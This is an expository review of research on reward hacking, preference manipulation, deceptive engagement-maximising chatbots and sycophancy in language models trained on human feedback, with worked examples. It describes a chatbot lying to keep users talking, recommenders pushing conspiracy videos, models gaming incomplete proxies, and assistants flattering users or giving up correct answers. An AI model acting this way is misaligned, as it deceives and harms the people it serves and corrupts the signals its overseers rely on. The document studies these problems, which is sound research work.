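Real-time reward favors the conspiracy videos over three steps, even though it seems reasonable to let the person living through each moment judge it. The videos earn −100 + 100 + 100, a total of 100, which is more than doing nothing earns. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to this objective. Final reward permits even more influence, because only the changed Bob judges what happened, so the videos earn more than doing nothing after a single step. Standard RLHF resembles final reward if each word of a reply counts as a step, since the rater judges the whole reply after reading it.

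Rewarding the system according to Bob's initial judgment protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he already believes in them, the policy that earns the most reward keeps him believing, and pulls him back if he begins to doubt. A therapy chatbot that optimised a user's initial preferences could entrench unhealthy ways of thinking in the same way. Optimising initial preferences can also change people in ways they will later regret, as it does with Derek.

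Natural shifts reward uses the preferences people would have developed anyway, so it doesn't hold them to the ones they had at the start. But Derek would have become ambitious anyway, so the system still pushes him into a life he will hate. The system also earns no reward for helping someone develop better judgment than they would have developed alone.

Under the constrained objective, the system may not affect how the person changes. This prevents unwanted influence, but in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues studied, the system's only option was to do nothing. The same rule would stop a therapist from helping a patient think differently.

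Myopic reward covers only the next step, so it rewards clickbait and overclaiming. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, a system trained this way keeps showing him conspiracy videos. Privileged reward is based on the wishes of one version of the person. It works if the developer picks the right version, but choosing that version is the original problem. Derek's example also shows that optimising for one version's wishes can create another version who is miserable.

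ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But a single version's objection rules out a policy, which leaves doing nothing as the only option for Bob and Derek.

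A designer could treat θ as another fact about the world and make it an input to a single reward function, but would still have to choose how to compare the scores of different versions of Bob. Scoring each step by Bob's judgment at the time is the same as using real-time reward.

The mathematics can't settle the choice either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For example, many people would welcome a personal trainer who nudges a tired client into exercise that the client objects to at first but is later glad of.

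These examples are tiny, and they assume that the system knows exactly how each version of the person would judge everything. They show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't show how often that would happen in practice or rule out a better objective. The comparisons with real training methods also make simplifying assumptions, including that the system can work out the person's cognitive state from what it observes. Still, more data about users wouldn't solve the problem, because it arises even when the system knows everything about them.

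In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond by judging how preferences change, and they separate passing wants from goals, identity and values. They say a good change should rest on sound beliefs, leave the person more capable, and be one the person endorses on reflection. These criteria fit the trainer and exclude the conspiracy videos, but someone still has to decide what counts as a sound belief.

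### Misleading a user who reasons correctly

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a model of emotional support chatbots to show that users can't always protect themselves by remembering that the chatbot gains from keeping them engaged and discounting what it tells them. The model applies Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011.

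In the model, a user needs support with probability p and is otherwise fine. The chatbot knows which is true and tells the user either "you need support" or "you're fine". The user then keeps talking only if they believe the probability that they need support is at least x. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 otherwise. The user knows how often the chatbot lies and updates their beliefs correctly.

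If p is below x, the user would leave without any message. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support the truth, and to tell users who are fine that they need support with probability

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

This is the highest rate of lying at which users still have enough reason to stay. The share who keep talking is then p/x.

With 100 users, p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, 30 users need support, and the chatbot tells them so. The formula gives a lying rate of 0.43, so the chatbot also tells 30 of the 70 who are fine that they need support. All 60 keep talking, because each knows that half of the people who get this message need support, which just meets their threshold. An honest chatbot would keep only 30, so lying doubles engagement even though no user has made a mistake in reasoning.

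More sceptical users get fewer lies. If x is 0.75, the chatbot can mislead only 10 of the 70, and 40 users stay.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that this deception doesn't make users worse off on average, but that is true only compared with having no information. In the model, a user gains 1 − x by talking when they need support and x by leaving when they don't. With p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, the average gain is 0.35 with the lying chatbot, 0.35 with no message and 0.50 with an honest chatbot. Lying therefore removes all the benefit users could have gained from the chatbot's knowledge. Pahuja and colleagues miss this because they assume that nobody would stay with an honest chatbot, just as nobody would stay with a silent one, although under their own rules a user who truthfully learns they need support would stay.

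They also consider users who have some sense of how they feel. If this sense is right with probability α, a chatbot that wants to convince even those who feel fine has to multiply its lying rate by (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.75 that means lying to 10 of the 70 instead of 30, so 40 users in total hear that they need support, and all of them stay. (The paper's formula for engagement gives 20, which can't be right, since honesty alone would keep 30.)

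The model unrealistically assumes that users know how often the chatbot lies, but dropping this assumption could make things worse for them. If users wrongly believed that the chatbot was always honest, it could tell all 100 that they needed support and keep them all. The model also covers only one exchange, so it leaves out what happens when users find out that the chatbot misled them. If those users left, lying would bring less reward, as long as the reward covered a long enough period.

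### Training still has to find the behaviour

All these arguments are about what would earn more reward, and a system may never learn the behaviour that earns it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues also warn that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the effect may be zero.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the reward. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, another behaviour earns more reward, or it never tries the behaviour during training.

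In RLHF, the larger the weight β on the KL penalty, the more reward a rare behaviour needs to become common. Suppose that the starting model chooses the flattering conversation once for every thousand times it chooses the candid one, and that flattery earns 0.2 more reward over two turns. If β is 0.1, training makes flattery about seven times as likely relative to candour, which still leaves it below 1%. If β is 0.02, flattery rises to about 96%. The incentive is the same in both cases, but only the second model would flatter most users. It could do so purely out of habit, since the calculation doesn't assume that the model has reward as a goal.

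Training can produce such behaviour in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from one- or two-turn conversations with simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. They had not assumed that manipulation would emerge, because the starting model had safety training and could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

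## What happens to the values that the reward leaves out?

A reward that leaves out something people value can lead a system to harm them, even if it gives the system no reason to change them. Suppose a chatbot's approval signal doesn't depend on whether users learn to do things for themselves. Teaching someone to fill in a tax form takes more of their time and patience than filling it in for them, so it may well get less approval. If it does, training the chatbot on approval will reduce users' independence.

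Being neutral about a value would mean keeping it at its current level, which requires either a term for it in the reward or a limit on what the system may do. Without either, two replies that differ only in the omitted value get the same score. Wang and colleagues argue that training then tends to favour the reply that is easier to produce, for example a fabricated argument rather than a valid proof.

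### A theorem about omitted values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions do damage. They assume that a person's utility U increases with each of several attributes of the world. The system maximises a proxy that increases with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the others. Resources are limited, so a state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

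If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the user's independence were still above that level. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so optimisation would not have settled yet.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may be harmless if that minimum is high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition: for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The condition typically holds when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources than the last. When it holds, fully optimising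 any incomplete proxy brings utility down to u or lower, for any u, if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. When it fails, a system can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without such a loss.

Suppose an assistant's users value three things: how pleasant its replies are, how accurate they are, and how independent they leave the user. Each has a score of at least 0, and the total value is the sum of the scores. Replies have limited room and users have limited patience, so the squares of the scores can total at most 99. The approval signal depends only on pleasantness, and training lowers accuracy and independence by equal amounts to increase pleasantness.

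| Stage of training | Pleasantness | Accuracy | Independence | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Total value at its highest | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| Some way past the peak | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Back to the starting value | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Approval at its highest | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

Approval rises throughout. Users benefit at first because the early replies were unpleasant to read, but by the end they have lost about a third of the value they started with. The final increase in pleasantness is less than one point, and it reduces accuracy and independence by a combined six points. The floor of zero limits the loss in this example. A false answer can be much worse than no answer, so a version of the model that allowed accuracy to fall far below zero could end with a very low total.

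The theorem fits real approval signals less closely. Most raters mark down errors they notice, so the reward omits only the errors they miss. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to the end, but developers stop training early and penalise large changes to the policy.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for proxies that are safe however training proceeds. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never increase the proxy while reducing the true reward.

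Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

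This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random whether to clean a room, the two-room proxy also becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten earns an average of 1.1 on the proxy and is worth 1.1 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day earns only 1 but is worth 2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in general. When a system can choose from all random policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same value and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each situation. Limiting the choice to policies that do well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. The result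 matters for language models because they choose replies at random, and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps.

With a finite list of policies, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that separates the policies can only rank them in one order or its reverse. A company choosing among five finished chatbots has a finite list, but would still have to find the right proxy without knowing the true reward.

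These results cover finite environments in which the reward depends only on the current situation and action. Their definition is also very strict: a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if training would never find them. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because a robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, the assistant in the table would count as hacking only once its pleasantness passed 9.

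### Impulsive and considered preferences

Even a company that only wants to make its users happy can leave out what they value, because it mostly sees their behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, even though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

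In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next with probability p, whatever the considered side wants. Otherwise the considered side decides. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and nothing from later items. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The average results of a visit are

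items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each.

| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
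| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If only p varies, engagement is highest at the point where welfare reaches zero. A company that kept increasing p would see sessions lengthen until users suddenly left. It couldn't tell from session length alone that welfare was falling. An increase from five items to nine would lower welfare from 10 to 6 if the content had become harder to put down, but raise it from 10 to 18 if users had more that they wanted to see.

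Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse, if content takes longer to satisfy them but each item is worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

Nobody's preferences change in this model, so the harm doesn't come from an influence incentive. The model treats the considered side's judgment as the user's true interest, which is debatable, since people are sometimes glad they spent an evening in a way they hadn't planned. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit. How far the model applies depends on how often people act on impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large numbers, disproportionately reflect quick emotional reactions.

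### Can users steer the system themselves?

Users can try to teach a system what they want by ignoring tempting content. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated when this is worth the effort. The paper uses a model in which a user's considered side decides whether to engage with something and their impulsive side decides for how long.

One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps people talking but delays their progress. Suppose it also has a more challenging mode that would help some users more, but uses the affirming mode by default because many others do want it. A user can refuse to engage with the affirming mode until the system switches, but gives up its benefits in the meantime. Let a be the value of an interaction in the affirming mode and b the value of one in the challenging mode. Refusing is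 worthwhile only if the user looks ahead more than

b/(b − a)

interactions. If b is 10 and a is 8, the user has to look more than 5 interactions ahead, and if a is 9.5, more than 20. Less patient users go along with the affirming mode, and the system keeps offering it.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. The threshold becomes

(b − ka + c)/(b − a)

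where c is the cost of the effort and k is how long the challenging mode holds the user's attention, as a fraction of how long the affirming mode does. With b = 10, a = 8, k = 0.5 and c = 1, the user has to look only 3.5 interactions ahead instead of 5.

The model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the system understands their strategies perfectly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an online experiment suggesting that users do change what they engage with to influence later recommendations. For example, someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want dozens like it. But a system that treated the skip as dislike would get their preferences wrong. The people most prone to act on impulse may also find it hardest to plan ahead.

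### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training models to win over an audience affects their honesty. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

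For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before that message. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared the test messages with their sources and flagged harmful content.

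The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
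| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Some of the errors were minor, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Others could mislead a buyer, such as a sales pitch that called a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

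The headline figures make the effects sound larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Under text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 in 1,024 pitches to 13, while its sales barely improved.

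Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so leaving accuracy out of the reward doesn't always reduce it. Accuracy falls only when it conflicts with appeal, and the two may not conflict in every task or from every starting point. El and Zou also mainly compare trained models with untrained ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training on the model's own writing.

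Results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found in one comparison that simulated people's answers clustered more closely around the average than real people's. Simulated audiences may therefore miss a minority who would object strongly to a false claim.

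El and Zou did test one trained model on real people, who preferred Llama's new sales pitches to the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result and suggests the gain in persuasiveness was real. The test doesn't show that people would keep rewarding false claims once they could check them, and El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

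### Why proxies often work

Many systems trained on approval or engagement are useful, which seems to count against these warnings. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that developers have usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care. They also describe experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings but not in the other four.

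One reason is that a proxy may reward something the system has neglected. At the start of the assistant example, a small amount of resources added seven times as much value when spent on pleasantness as on accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small gains in a proxy increase utility if the proxy covers the attributes where extra resources do the most good and the system doesn't waste resources. As those attributes improve, others become more important, so developers have to revise the proxy.

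Engagement can be a good proxy under similar restrictions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising it gives users nearly the best possible welfare if they rarely continue on impulse and all content is about equally valuable. In their model, suppose the chance that a user continues on impulse (p) never exceeds 0.05, the average value per item stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best content for users leads to sessions of five items. Maximising engagement then lowers users' welfare by at most about 1.2 from a possible total of about 10. These conditions seem more likely to hold for a reference tool than for an endless video feed.

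The effect on true value also depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, treat a proxy as the true value plus an error. If value and error both follow bell curves and value varies more, the true value keeps rising as selection for high proxy scores gets stronger. For example, if the two are independent and value has four times the variance of error, the true value rises by about 0.8 points on average for each extra point on the proxy. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values, the highest scores come mostly from error. In one of their examples, large errors also tend to occur with low value, and stronger selection drives the true value towards its minimum.

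Rare errors can also stay hidden until selection is strong. If one reply in a thousand contains flattery, and the reward model scores that kind of reply above all others, users will see it 0.4% of the time when the system picks the best of 4 replies and 63% of the time when it picks the best of 1,000. A developer who tested only best-of-4 selection could reasonably conclude that the reward model worked well.

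Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar argument about much more capable systems. They agree that most known reward hacking has been benign. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a system that finds the best policy for a fixed reward based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. Because the proof assumes a fixed reward, it doesn't cover developers who keep correcting the reward, though they can only correct the harms they notice.

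## How does training turn a small bias in ratings into flattery?

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. Most research has studied agreement, because it is easier to check whether a model dropped a correct answer than whether it praised a poem too much. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four kinds:

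- Feedback: the assistants were more positive about an argument, poem or maths solution when users said they had written it or liked it.
- "Are you sure?": users questioned correct answers, and the assistants often apologised or switched. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Answers: when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.
- Mimicry: when users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

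Newer models have the same problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average.

### How strongly do ratings favour agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They fitted a model to predict from these labels which reply the crowdworker preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

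The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on this data, had the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, comparing persuasive replies that agreed with the user against replies that corrected the user. The test was demanding because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

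Agreement is often correct, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge how much each reply in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Their figures imply that when two replies differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on replies. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, they preferred it 52% of the time.

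Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the results depended on the dataset. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it won 2 points less often than it lost. How much ratings favor agreement therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to consider.

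### How optimisation amplifies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias like this makes a model more sycophantic. For example, a user might state a false belief to a model that agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. The reward model might score agreement 1 and correction 0.

With s = 1/β as the strength of optimisation, the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty is

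new probability = original probability × exp(s × reward) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At strength 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and correction keeps its weight of 0.7. Agreement's share is now 0.82/1.52, or 54%. At strength 2 it is 76%.

Their first theorem gives the change for any reward. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

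change in the share that agree = Cov(A, exp(s × reward)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is calculated over the starting model's replies. It is positive if agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(s × reward) than the others. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share that agreed at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(s × reward) among agreeing and correcting replies. In the example, the change at strength 1 is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1)/1.52 = 0.24, which is the increase from 30% to 54%.

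The factor p(1 − p) appears because training can only reweight replies that the model already gives. A model that agreed with the false belief 1% of the time would reach only 7% at strength 2. Starting with a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is therefore one way to limit amplification.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. With four replies to choose from, the user sees a correction only if all four are corrections. The chance of that is 0.7⁴ = 24%, so the user sees agreement 76% of the time.

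Whether weak optimisation raises or lowers sycophancy depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, sycophancy rises. Strong optimisation gives more weight to rare, very high scores. For example, if every correction scores 1, while one in ten agreeing replies is so persuasive that it scores 3 and the rest score 0, corrections have the higher average. Optimisation at strength 0.5 then lowers agreement from 30% to 26%, but optimisation at strength 2 raises it from 30% to 71%.

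### How the bias gets into the reward

The reward model learns directly how to rank agreeing replies against correcting ones only from comparisons between the two. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins these comparisons. They prove that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there is enough data, the mean reward gap between the two kinds of reply equals this bias. If raters choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, which is the gap in the example. If they choose it 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2.

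| Strength of optimisation | Share agreeing, if raters choose agreement 73% of the time | Share agreeing, if they choose it 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 34% |
| 2 | 76% | 39% |
| 5 | 98% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99% | 76% |

A slight bias can therefore have a large effect if the developer optimises hard enough. Best-of-4 gives 76% in both columns because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap between them. In practice, the scores within each group vary and overlap, so a small gap would affect selection less than this.

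How often agreement wins isn't always a good guide to the mean gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the mean gap is slightly negative because the bad replies lose by so much.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement with false beliefs because they find it kinder or because they hold the same beliefs. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with thumbs-up clicks. They therefore conjecture that feedback from users produces more sycophancy than feedback from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

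### Do real reward models behave this way?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the replies. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

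They then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the average score had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this result, but it is not a very strict test because the same reward model measured the difference in average scores and selected the replies. They also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before it.

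The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone or length of the replies as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style. Some prompts also contained no false belief. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer.

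Because correction was favoured on most prompts, optimisation can reduce sycophancy overall. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects in 2023. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model made one model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often.

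### Penalising agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/s) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreement and returns its share to 30%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the penalty keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the reward. But it doesn't reduce agreement below the original 30%.

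The right penalty differs between prompts and can change with the strength of optimisation. In the example with rare persuasive replies, it is 0 at strength 0.5 and 0.86 at strength 2. Calculating it for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Replies to some prompts would still become more sycophantic, and replies to others less so.

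The larger difficulty is detecting agreement with false beliefs. The developer must know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty will also punish agreement with true ones. The detector must also recognise agreement when a reply only hints at it or leaves out facts that count against the user. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing replies, those replies keep their full reward. With a penalty of 1, total agreement then rises to 41% at strength 2 and 87% at strength 5. Nearly all the increase is in agreement that the detector misses, so a developer who used the same detector to measure progress would think that sycophancy had fallen.

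Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would.

They also think their results support replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges. But AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the supportiveness rubric penalised replies that challenged the user's position. They trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics and on 20 that rewarded the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. They had picked values that seemed likely to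 cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Which stage of training causes sycophancy?

A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and finally trains on preferences (RLHF). Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Since then, researchers have attributed sycophancy to each of the three stages.

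*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is partly because they were measuring different behaviours. The team gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, which came from five families and were saved at different stages of training. In some tests, a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In others, the user objected after the model answered.

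Every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. Merely stating that an answer was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it, so part of the effect isn't deference.

When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, starting with the versions that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then increased this tendency in the OLMo 2 family and reduced it in the Tülu 3 family.

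Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion moves it by more than its lead, which is how strongly it favoured its own answer over the suggested one. If a suggestion moves two models by 2 units, a model with a lead of 1 switches and a model with a lead of 4 doesn't, though both gave the user's opinion the same weight. Later training multiplied these leads by roughly 2 to 20. A model can therefore seem less sycophantic just because it is more confident, and it will also be harder to correct when it is wrong. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to the largest current chatbots.

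In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the flattery to the early stages of training. They ran three tests on three open model families, measuring how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it, how often it sides with the user's opinion, and how often it validates users or avoids challenging them when giving personal advice.

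| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
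| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The base models' high scores on the first test seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' results, but the models may have given in because the user's objections here included arguments and citations.

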